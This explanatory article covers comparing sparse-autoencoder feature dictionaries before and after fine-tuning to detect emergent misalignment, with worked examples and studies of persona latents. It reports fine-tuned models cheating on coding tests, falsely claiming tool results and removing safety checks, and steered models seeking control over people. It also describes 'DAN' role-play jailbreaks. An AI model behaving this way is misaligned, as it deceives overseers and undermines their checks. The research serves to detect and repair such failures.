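# Comparing feature dictionaries to find unexpected effects of fine-tuning

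## Fine-tuning side effects and feature dictionaries

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, more specialised collection of text. For example, a developer might take a model that can continue almost any document and train it to act as a chat assistant or write code in a company's house style. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the training examples more probable. Many different internal changes would do this about equally well, and some of them also alter the model's behaviour on prompts that look nothing like the examples.

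Model diffing means comparing the internal representations of two models, here the same model before and after fine-tuning. Researchers use it to look for side effects that ordinary tests may not show. One family of methods breaks the models' internal states into features from a large dictionary, many of which people can interpret, and checks which features have changed.

### Effects wider than the data

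The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning (further training on a small, single-subject dataset). Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code, using 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, as one would expect, but it also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

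Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% figure rests on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the team's 48 pre-registered questions, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested twelve open models, comparing insecure-code and secure-code training on each. Only two models were reliably worse after insecure-code training on both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits that pattern, reporting lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters. The effect is real but varies between models, and large models seem to be the susceptible ones.

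Emergent misalignment can also occur without training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o by fine-tuning the model on wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it in a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each of its answers and has no bad answers to copy.

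Questioning a fine-tuned model can miss these side effects if nobody thinks of the right questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation. Under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, they mixed harmless recipes with poisonous ones, and every poisonous recipe was for fish. The fine-tuned model was harmless on general questions but misaligned in 8.7% of its replies to a user who felt bored on a fishing trip. A tester who had not seen the training data would have little reason to mention fishing.

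### Activations and directions

Model diffing instead starts with a model's internal activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each activation has 2,304 entries.

Most entries in an activation tend to respond to several things with no obvious connection, rather than to a single concept. The usual working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions, meaning fixed proportions among many entries. Suppose a toy model has three entries per activation, and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for French text. If a token's activation is (3, 4, 1), multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5, which measures how strongly "French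 text" is present.

Three entries leave room for only three perpendicular directions, and a real model surely has more concepts than entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more concepts than they have dimensions when each concept occurs rarely. They do this through superposition, which means letting the concepts' directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference. If two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.08, a concept present at strength 5 along one also adds a false 0.4 along the other. This does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

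Researchers have not settled how far this describes large models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition a hypothesis. They list cases in which a model represents something by a curved surface or another structure that no single direction captures. Every method that looks for directions could miss a fine-tuning change of that kind.

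### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent (many papers say "feature"): a direction plus a rule for how strongly it is active on a given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the rule for latent $i$ and the reconstruction of an activation $x$ as

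$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $e_i$, $b_i$ and $c$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each latent is either off or positively active. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstructed activation. Suppose the toy model's dictionary has six latents, including one for French text with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and one for questions with decoder vector (0, 0, 1). The activation (3, 4, 1) is then 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1), so the French latent has strength 5, the question latent has strength 1, and the other four are at zero.

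Training has to find a dictionary that makes such short descriptions possible. It minimises, on average over a large number of activations,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| .$$

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to each latent's activation times the length of its decoder vector, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the example, the weighted penalty is 6λ. The penalty includes decoder length because an activation of 5 on a vector of length 1 adds the same thing to the reconstruction as an activation of 0.5 on the same vector scaled to length 10. If the penalty depended on activation alone, it would be ten times smaller in the second case, and training would lower it by lengthening the vectors without making the description any shorter. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that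 number stays constant under small adjustments and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active, and in this way the team found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was not captured by the dictionary. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

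The L1 penalty grows with the strength of active latents as well as their number, so the trained dictionary underestimates how strongly concepts are present. For a single latent with a decoder vector of length 1 and a true strength $a$, the best $f$ minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true strength of 5 becomes 4.5 and a true strength of 0.4 becomes 0. Removing the 0.4 helps when it is interference from a neighbouring direction. But when it is a concept the model weakly represents, the dictionary misses it, and in a comparison of two models such misses can make an old concept look new.

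BatchTopK sparse autoencoders are trained without the sparsity penalty. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $n \times k$ largest latent activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, leave their values unchanged, and set the rest to zero. Each token uses $k$ latents on average, but the number can vary. With $k$ = 2 and a batch of three tokens, six latent activations are kept, perhaps one each for two simple tokens and four for a complicated one. On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues saw some tokens use a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from many batches replaces the ranking, so that the result for one token does not depend on the others in its batch.

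### Steering

A latent that is active on all the right passages may still have no influence on what the model writes. Steering tests for influence by adding a multiple of a direction $v$ to the model's activation $h$ as it runs, giving $h + \alpha v$, and observing how its behaviour changes. For example, adding 2 times the question vector (0, 0, 1) to (3, 4, 1) gives (3, 4, 3), which strengthens the "question" component, while adding −1 times the vector gives (3, 4, 0), which removes it. Wang and colleagues added multiples of a latent's decoder vector to every token's activation at one layer. They capped the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, since a large enough multiple of almost any direction will produce nonsense.

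If steering along a direction makes the original model malicious, and steering the opposite way makes the fine-tuned model less malicious, that is decent evidence that the direction has a causal role. It is weaker evidence about mechanism because, as Barez and colleagues warn, an intervention can disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour through a path the model does not normally use.

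### What a screen is for

Steering with every latent in a dictionary of millions, and grading the answers, would take a great deal of compute. Wang and colleagues instead ranked their 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, kept 1,000 for steering, and ended with 10 that strongly controlled misalignment. The ranking served as a screen, a quick test that narrows a large population to a short list for closer testing. As with a mammogram, a positive result needs to be confirmed by further tests before anyone acts on it.

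The quality of a screen depends on its recall, which is the share of relevant items it catches, and on how many irrelevant items it flags. If 20 of 2.1 million latents matter, and a screen catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest, its list will contain about 2,100 irrelevant latents and 18 relevant ones. More than 99% of the list is irrelevant, but the closer tests only have to cover about a thousandth of the original latents. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a comparison method as a "high-recall screening tool" that can flag thousands of features, only a small fraction of which are meaningful risks.

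Missed latents are harder to notice than irrelevant ones. Irrelevant latents waste effort, but the closer tests can weed them out. Researchers can count missed latents only if they already know what there was to find. They therefore test detection methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that without such known answers it is hard to compare diffing methods objectively. However, a flaw put in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

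### Why compare two models

A dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model alone would contain many latents for sinister concepts, but their presence would be little evidence of what fine-tuning did. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and cautioned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. Any model trained on a large part of human writing will have such latents, whether or not it is dangerous.

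Examining what fine-tuning changed is more informative than examining the whole model. Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tools of software engineering, which show a programmer the 50 lines that an update altered so that nobody has to reread the other million. Dumas and colleagues give a reason to expect a similarly short list for language models. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training and aims at narrower changes, so its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model. This is only an expectation, and it will hold better for fine-tuning on a few thousand coding examples than for the long process that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant.

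Fine-tuning's effects are hard to isolate with the obvious method, which is to train one SAE on the model before fine-tuning and another on the model after, and then look for latents that only the later dictionary has. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often have fewer than half their latents in common. Two separately trained dictionaries would therefore differ a great deal even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

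Researchers have made the dictionaries comparable in three ways. Wang and colleagues use one fixed dictionary for both models and measure which latents become more active. Trenton Bricken and colleagues retrain a dictionary in stages, introducing the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model separately to distinguish their effects. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, jointly on both models, with a separate decoder vector per model for each latent.

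## Comparing the activations of one dictionary before and after fine-tuning

The simplest way to make two models' latents comparable is to pass both models' activations through one fixed SAE. Each latent then has the same decoder vector and activation rule for both models, so any difference in its activity must come from the models. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* points out that refitting the SAE after fine-tuning would lose this advantage, even if it started from the old dictionary.

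### The four steps

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the text predictor that OpenAI later turned into a chat assistant. They used about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. Their TopK SAE keeps only the 64 strongest latents for each token. They then froze the SAE and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning.

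Their procedure starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. It needs a set of prompts that bring the behaviour out and a grader that scores it. For emergent misalignment, they used 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another language model grade the answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both models on the prompts, pass their activations through the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens, separately for each model.
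2. Subtract the original model's averages from the fine-tuned model's, and rank the latents by how much they increased.
3. Steer with the latents at the top of the ranking, and keep those that strengthen the behaviour in the original model and, with the sign reversed, weaken it in the fine-tuned model.
4. Interpret the latents that remain.

The ranking score for latent $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_i(x'_t) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_i(x_t),$$

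where $x_t$ is the original model's activation at token $t$, $x'_t$ is the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token, and $f_i$ is the latent's activation rule. If a latent averages 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.5 after it, its score is 0.4.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

With one answer per question, steering with each of the 2.1 million latents would require more than 92 million answers, compared with 44,000 for the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues first steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, always adding a vector about 40% as long as a typical activation. In their experience, this usually produced an interesting behaviour without making the answers incoherent. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment.

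The suitable steering strength varies between latents, so the researchers tested each of the 40 at 15 strengths, from 5% to 75% of the typical activation length. For each latent, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and used the misalignment score at that strength. The ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly were mostly related to toxic, sarcastic or fictional speech. Steering in the opposite direction with these latents made the misaligned models less misaligned.

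The final ten latents ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 by increase in activation, so a list of 100 would have missed six of them. None of the nine latents with the largest increases were among the ten, so a large increase is weak evidence that a latent drives the behaviour. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) also kept the top 1,000 when applying the procedure to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images as well as text, but there is no reason to expect the same cutoff to suit every model and dictionary.

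A replication on smaller models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), found an even weaker connection between a latent's rank and its effect. It compared fine-tuned versions of four open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. The average activation changed at all for only 7–27% of the latents, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. The team listed the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases for each of three kinds of bad advice, then read descriptions of the latents before steering with any of them. Most of the listed latents had no evident connection with alignment and tracked things like conversation structure, particular tokens or prompt format.

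Vetter and colleagues picked 126 latents with suggestive descriptions, and steering with 25 of these induced misalignment. A latent's place in the ranking did not correlate with its steering effect in any of the four models. As a control, they steered three of the models with latents drawn at random from the same lists. These produced coherent misaligned answers at average rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the latents picked by description. The ranking had ruled out more than 99% of the dictionary, but the descriptions were needed to choose well among the remaining latents. Reading descriptions first takes less work than steering with every latent on the list, but the team acknowledges that it can miss a relevant latent whose description sounds harmless. Another option is to replace the activation ranking with attribution, an estimate of how much each latent affects the output.

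### Choices that change the ranking

A latent's activation can only rise on text that activates it, so the ranking depends on the prompts. Wang and colleagues say their method had an unfair advantage because they began with questions already known to reveal the problem. To see how much this helped, they repeated the ranking on 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. Four of the ten final latents were in the top 100 of the new ranking, four more were in the top 1,000, and the other two fell outside it. The four in the top 100 also had the strongest steering effects, so the loss was modest. The fine-tuning data may be the better choice for a side effect that depends on a particular subject, like the misalignment tied to fishing, since that data is sure to include the subject. But the steering step still needs questions that show the behaviour.

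The choice of tokens can matter as much. Suppose the prompts contain 100 tokens. Latent A rises by 8 on one token and does not change on the other 99, while latent B rises by 0.2 on every token. Averaged over all tokens, A scores 8/100 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2, so B ranks higher, although A's change is 40 times as large where it occurs. If a few thousand latents behave like B, A will not appear in the top 1,000. A latent that responds to the trigger word of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs switch on, could easily look like A. Ranking by the largest rise on any token would put A first, but it would also promote latents that rise sharply on one odd token for no interesting reason.

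Averaging therefore favours latents that stay active over long passages. Wang and colleagues observed that many of their ten latents are like this, responding to a property of a whole passage rather than to particular words. Emergent misalignment may well work through such latents, but the ranking would have tended to select them even if it didn't.

The order of averaging and encoding also matters. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a variant that averages the activations over 115 neutral prompts and then passes only this mean through a frozen SAE, repeating the measurement at intervals during fine-tuning. This takes little compute but can miss rare concepts. If a concept has strength 8 on one token in 100 and is absent elsewhere, its strength in the mean activation is 0.08, which may be too weak to activate its latent.

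Other researchers measure activations at a single position. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026), a study of how chat models refuse harmful requests, uses the last token before the model's reply. By then the model has processed the whole request and is about to start its answer, so the activation of a latent that prepares the answer is not diluted by dozens of earlier tokens. However, this method misses anything that happens only in the middle of the prompt or the reply.

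If the averages include replies, the comparison also depends on who wrote them. Differences in latent activity come from the models themselves when both process the same text. But if each model processes its own replies, a latent for toxic language may rise simply because the fine-tuned model wrote toxic text, which a reader could have seen without an SAE.

A second kind of score bypasses the latents' activation rules. It uses the mean activation shift $\delta$, the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the original model's, and measures how closely each decoder vector points in the same direction:

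$$s_i = \frac{\delta \cdot d_i}{\|\delta\|\,\|d_i\|}.$$

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It can pick up a change too weak to activate the latent. It can also give a high score to a latent that neither model activates, if the latent's decoder vector happens to lie near the shift. The two scores partly agree. Three of the four latents that induced misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' Llama model, and one of the latents that did so in their Qwen model, had also appeared in earlier work that ranked latents by cosine similarity.

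Both scores use averages, so opposite changes can cancel. If fine-tuning strengthens a concept on half the tokens and weakens it equally on the other half, the mean shift is zero. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, instead takes the difference between the two models' activations at each token, subtracts the mean difference, and finds the main directions along which the remaining differences vary. Comparing those directions with the decoder vectors can reveal changes that cancel in the mean, but not changes that are the same on every token.

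Ranking latents only by increases leaves out those that fine-tuning suppressed. Among the largest decreases, Vetter and colleagues found latents for refusals, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Some of these were as useful for repairing the model as the latents that increased. In Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.3%. However, a decrease doesn't always mean suppression, because under a TopK rule a latent can also fall when other latents displace it from the 64 strongest.

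The last choice is which model's activations to subtract. Wang and colleagues subtracted those of the model before fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues subtracted those of a model fine-tuned on good answers to questions from the same field, so that latents that rise after any medical training, for example, would cancel out. This isolates the effect of the bad answers when a matching set of good ones exists. It is less suitable for a general search, because it would also cancel out side effects that the good and bad training share.

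### What a fixed dictionary leaves out

The main weakness of this design is that the SAE was fitted to the earlier model and cannot gain a latent. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, the dictionary has no entry for it. Because the SAE's reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder vectors, the mean activation shift splits exactly into two parts:

$$\delta = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i \;+\; (\bar{\varepsilon}' - \bar{\varepsilon}).$$

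The first part is the sum of the decoder vectors, each weighted by its feature's ranking score. The second is the change in the average reconstruction error, from $\bar{\varepsilon}$ before fine-tuning to $\bar{\varepsilon}'$ after it. The ranking uses only the first part.

Suppose a toy dictionary contains only a latent for French text, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a latent for questions, (0, 0, 1). Fine-tuning adds 2 times a new direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0), which turns the activation (3, 4, 1) into (4.6, 2.8, 1). The strength of the French direction is still 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 5, and that of the question direction is still 1, so both latents have a score of zero and the whole change is in the error. In a dictionary of millions, some latents will probably overlap with the new direction, and the change may then appear as small rises in many latents whose descriptions have little to do with it.

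In early work from 2024, researchers found that an SAE trained on a base model usually also reconstructs the corresponding chat model's activations well, although the transfer failed badly for one small Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that SAEs transfer, while Chopra cites it as evidence that they are fragile.

Galichin and colleagues measured the loss more systematically, with SAEs of 65,536 latents at three depths in six pairs of base and chat models. The share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5% from pre-training text to chat text, and by only another 2–3% from the base model to the chat model. Most of the loss therefore came from the unfamiliar kind of text. This helps when comparing two chat models on the same prompts, because the unfamiliar text affects both models.

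Galichin and colleagues also examined the tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most, which made up 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's error was 30–70% as large as the squared difference between the two models' activations, so the SAE captured something specific to the chat model. Yet the latents active in both models made up only 10–50% of those active in either. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. Good reconstruction supports this conclusion but does not prove it, because a large dictionary can approximate an unfamiliar vector by combining unrelated latents.

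Their own case study shows the limits of the approximation. In Gemma 2 2B, they tried to rebuild the direction that controls refusal from the 64 latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, leaving 74% of the true direction's squared length unexplained. Even so, removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding the rebuilt direction to the activations on harmless requests produced refusals only about half the time. A fixed dictionary can thus capture enough of a behaviour to find and partly control it while missing most of its direction.

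To measure how much the latent activations themselves change, Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model with 26 layers, on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. Published SAEs for the original model stayed frozen throughout. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training, first for the raw activations and then for the latent activations of an SAE with 262,144 latents.

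| Fine-tuning task | Examples | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Using tools | 50 | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

The latents changed most at layer 22 in every task, and kept changing as training went on. For logical inference, the similarity at that layer had already fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples. Chopra interprets the difference between the latent and raw activation results as a sign of a large change that comparing the raw activations does not reveal.

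Part of the contrast comes from the measures themselves. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them. The SAE magnifies some small differences because each latent is off below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and a concept's strength falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the latent's activation drops from 1.05 to 0. Running the same SAE on the original activations plus random noise as large as the change from fine-tuning would show how much of the decline is specific to fine-tuning.

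Chopra reports the same pattern for SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, but dictionary width affected which latents changed. Chopra shifted the original activations along the most disruptive directions of change, recorded which latents most often switched on or off, and had a language model classify them. In the smallest dictionary at layer 22, 42.5% of the latents recorded for tool use were unrelated to any assistant skill, compared with 26% in the middle one and 12% in the largest. For the refusal task, the share fell from 40% to 20% to 10%. A plausible reason is that a small dictionary has to pack several concepts into one latent. But each percentage is based on 10 to 50 latents, logical inference showed no such decline, and the results at layer 7 were erratic.

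The counts also only weakly support Chopra's claim that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly alters early layers. The refusal task had 30 switching latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra recorded ten latents for each direction flagged as unusually disruptive, so these counts reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest otherwise, because the refusal task, like the others, changed latents most at layer 22.

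A rise in reconstruction error is the warning sign that the dictionary has stopped fitting, because it means the dictionary captures less of the model. Low latent similarity alone does not show this, since the comparison is designed to find changes in latents. The worst case among these studies is in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the original model's dictionary "effectively collapses" on the representations that standard fine-tuning produces. When training included a penalty for moving away from the original representations, an overall similarity measure stayed at 1.0, but the overlap in features was only 0.67.

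Wang and colleagues expected a fixed SAE to work for emergent misalignment because their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and they suggest crosscoders for longer training. Vetter and colleagues also recommend crosscoders for finding features that form during fine-tuning. Whether fine-tuning is brief enough for a fixed SAE probably depends on the model and the training method as well as the amount of data, since 2,000 examples substantially changed Gemma's latents. Comparing the SAE's reconstruction error on both models before ranking latents takes little compute. This will show if the SAE fits the fine-tuned model badly, but it can easily miss a single new direction that accounts for a tiny share of the variance.

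## Persona latents in emergently misaligned models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad code and bad advice. Most of the ten latents left at the end of their search track a tone or a kind of speaker, and none is about code, medicine or cars. The team interpreted each latent by reading the web pages and chat logs on which it was most active. The table lists the ten latents, beginning with the four that controlled misalignment most strongly. Each latent's number is its rank by increase in activation.

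| Latent | Label | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical advice that encourages reckless schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Reported speech with a sarcastic tone |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
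| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about pop-culture franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous narration | Stories and other text of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down serious events |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

### The toxic persona latent

On web text, latent #10 is most active on quotations from characters whom the context has already shown to be morally questionable. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives three examples: German servicemen laughing about their attacks on English towns, a schemer in a Harry Potter story plotting to trap Harry into marriage, and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. The tokens with the highest activations are often unremarkable, which suggests that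 the latent depends more on who is speaking than on which words they use. One of the strongest examples, a tongue-in-cheek history of Texas and its oil, fits this pattern less well.

In chat logs, the same latent is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. In many jailbreaks, the user tells the model to play a character without rules, such as "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). Others disguise a harmful request as historical research or fiction. Wang and colleagues compared the latent's peak activation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. The peak was higher for a character-based jailbreak than for an ordinary prompt about 96% of the time, and higher than for another kind of jailbreak about 93% of the time. This is the best evidence for calling #10 a persona latent, one that tracks a type of character or speaker,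 because a latent for harmful content in general should not distinguish so well between kinds of jailbreak.

The sarcasm latents are related but distinct. Latent #89 is active throughout long passages of mock advice, such as parody yoga instructions that include falling on your neck. Latent #31 responds more to descriptions of other people's sarcasm, and #55 to sarcastic lines from characters. In chat logs, all three are most active when a user asks for a sarcastic assistant. Their decoder vectors are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but not similar enough for the three to be duplicates.

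### Steering toward and away from misalignment

Adding the decoder vector of #10 to the original GPT-4o's activations produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain. In response to a prompt offering one wish, the steered model generated a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Adding the vectors of the other nine latents also induced misalignment, and subtracting any of the ten vectors from the misaligned models' activations reduced it.

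Subtracting the #10 direction removed almost all the misalignment from the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but left some in the model fine-tuned on bad legal advice. Steering strongly enough to produce misalignment also made some answers incoherent or caused them to break off. OpenAI describes adding one vector everywhere as a "blunt instrument" compared with the subtler changes that fine-tuning can make.

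Further fine-tuning also reversed the misalignment. After Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on only 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on 120 examples of correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. The activation of latent #10 fell in both cases, but stayed above its original level after the health advice.

### Separating misaligned models from aligned ones

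Wang and colleagues then measured how much the activation of #10, averaged over the 44 test questions, rose in models fine-tuned on good and bad versions of each dataset. It rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, so a single cutoff separated the two groups. For several of the latents, the average activation on just one question was enough to classify models accurately. Questions chosen to provoke misalignment worked better for this than ordinary instructions.

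This test did not use new models, though. The researchers had picked latent #10 from a ranking based on nine of the misaligned models, and every model was a version of GPT-4o. The result shows that the change is consistent across subjects as different as car maintenance and mathematics, but not that the same cutoff would work after a different kind of training.

What counts as aligned also matters. The team fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests, for example by skipping them. None of this model's answers to the 44 questions were misaligned, but it was more likely to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. Its #10 activation was between those of the secure-code models and the broadly misaligned models.

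### Different data, different misbehaviour

The fine-tuned models differ greatly in ways that a single misalignment score doesn't capture, so Wang and colleagues tested them on 179 prompts covering several kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. The style of the training errors also mattered. In each field, the team had produced one set of obviously wrong answers, some cartoonish, and one set of subtly wrong answers with plausible technical detail. Models trained on the subtle errors were less likely to recommend crimes or give absurd answers.

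The latents that became more active partly matched the kind of bad advice used in training. Obviously wrong advice tended to raise the two sarcasm latents, #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice tended to raise #249, the latent for understatement. This makes sense, since bad advice with a calm technical explanation plays down a danger. The steering results were consistent with this pattern. Of all the latents, #55 had the strongest effect on the rate of absurd answers when steered, and models trained on obvious errors had both more #55 activation and more absurd answers.

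Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 made it recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while steering with #31 did reduce its accuracy. No single latent's effect matched any fine-tuned model's mixture of misbehaviour. The comparison used only one training run per dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to random variation between training runs.

Repeating the search on the model that had learned to cheat on coding tests produced different latents again. Among the 100 latents whose activation rose most on prompts testing for deception, sabotage and invented facts, one activated on characters deceiving each other and another on descriptions of crimes. Neither was among the ten original latents, so monitoring only those ten would have missed both. Steering with the deception latent strongly increased false claims about tools, and steering with the crime latent had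 the largest effect on sabotage of oversight.

### The latents that fell

The original search covered only latents that increased after fine-tuning. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the 1,000 latents that decreased most, using the same dictionary. Steering the misaligned models with each latent, this time by adding its direction to restore what fine-tuning had weakened, again led to a list of ten latents. Five of them track advice or explanations, and two track the answers in question-and-answer text. The others include latents for formal documents and sad news.

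The latent with the largest decrease (#-1) also had the strongest restoring effect. Adding its direction brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. All the other restoring latents made the answers less coherent.

OpenAI calls latent #-1 the "assistant persona" latent. On web text, it is most active on practical explanations for consumers. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, where it is more active than any other latent in the dictionary. It is also slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the model's instructions.

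Subtracting most of the restoring latents from the original GPT-4o's activations produced little misalignment, whereas the toxic and sarcastic latents could both cause misalignment and reduce it. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned personas drive the behaviour and the assistant latents protect against it. That fits the results, but adding #-1 may only mask the problem, since it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, which would hide malice whatever its cause. The large decrease in #-1 after fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence about what went wrong than its success as a repair.

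### Replications on open models

A project in the Anthropic Fellows Program independently looked for such latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. The researchers trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents and ranked the latents by how closely their decoder vectors matched the mean activation shift just before the reply. They read descriptions of the top 200 latents and used those latents to steer the models. The results pointed to layers 7–11 in Llama and 11–15 in Qwen. For each model, the researchers then chose ten latents that seemed relevant to misalignment.

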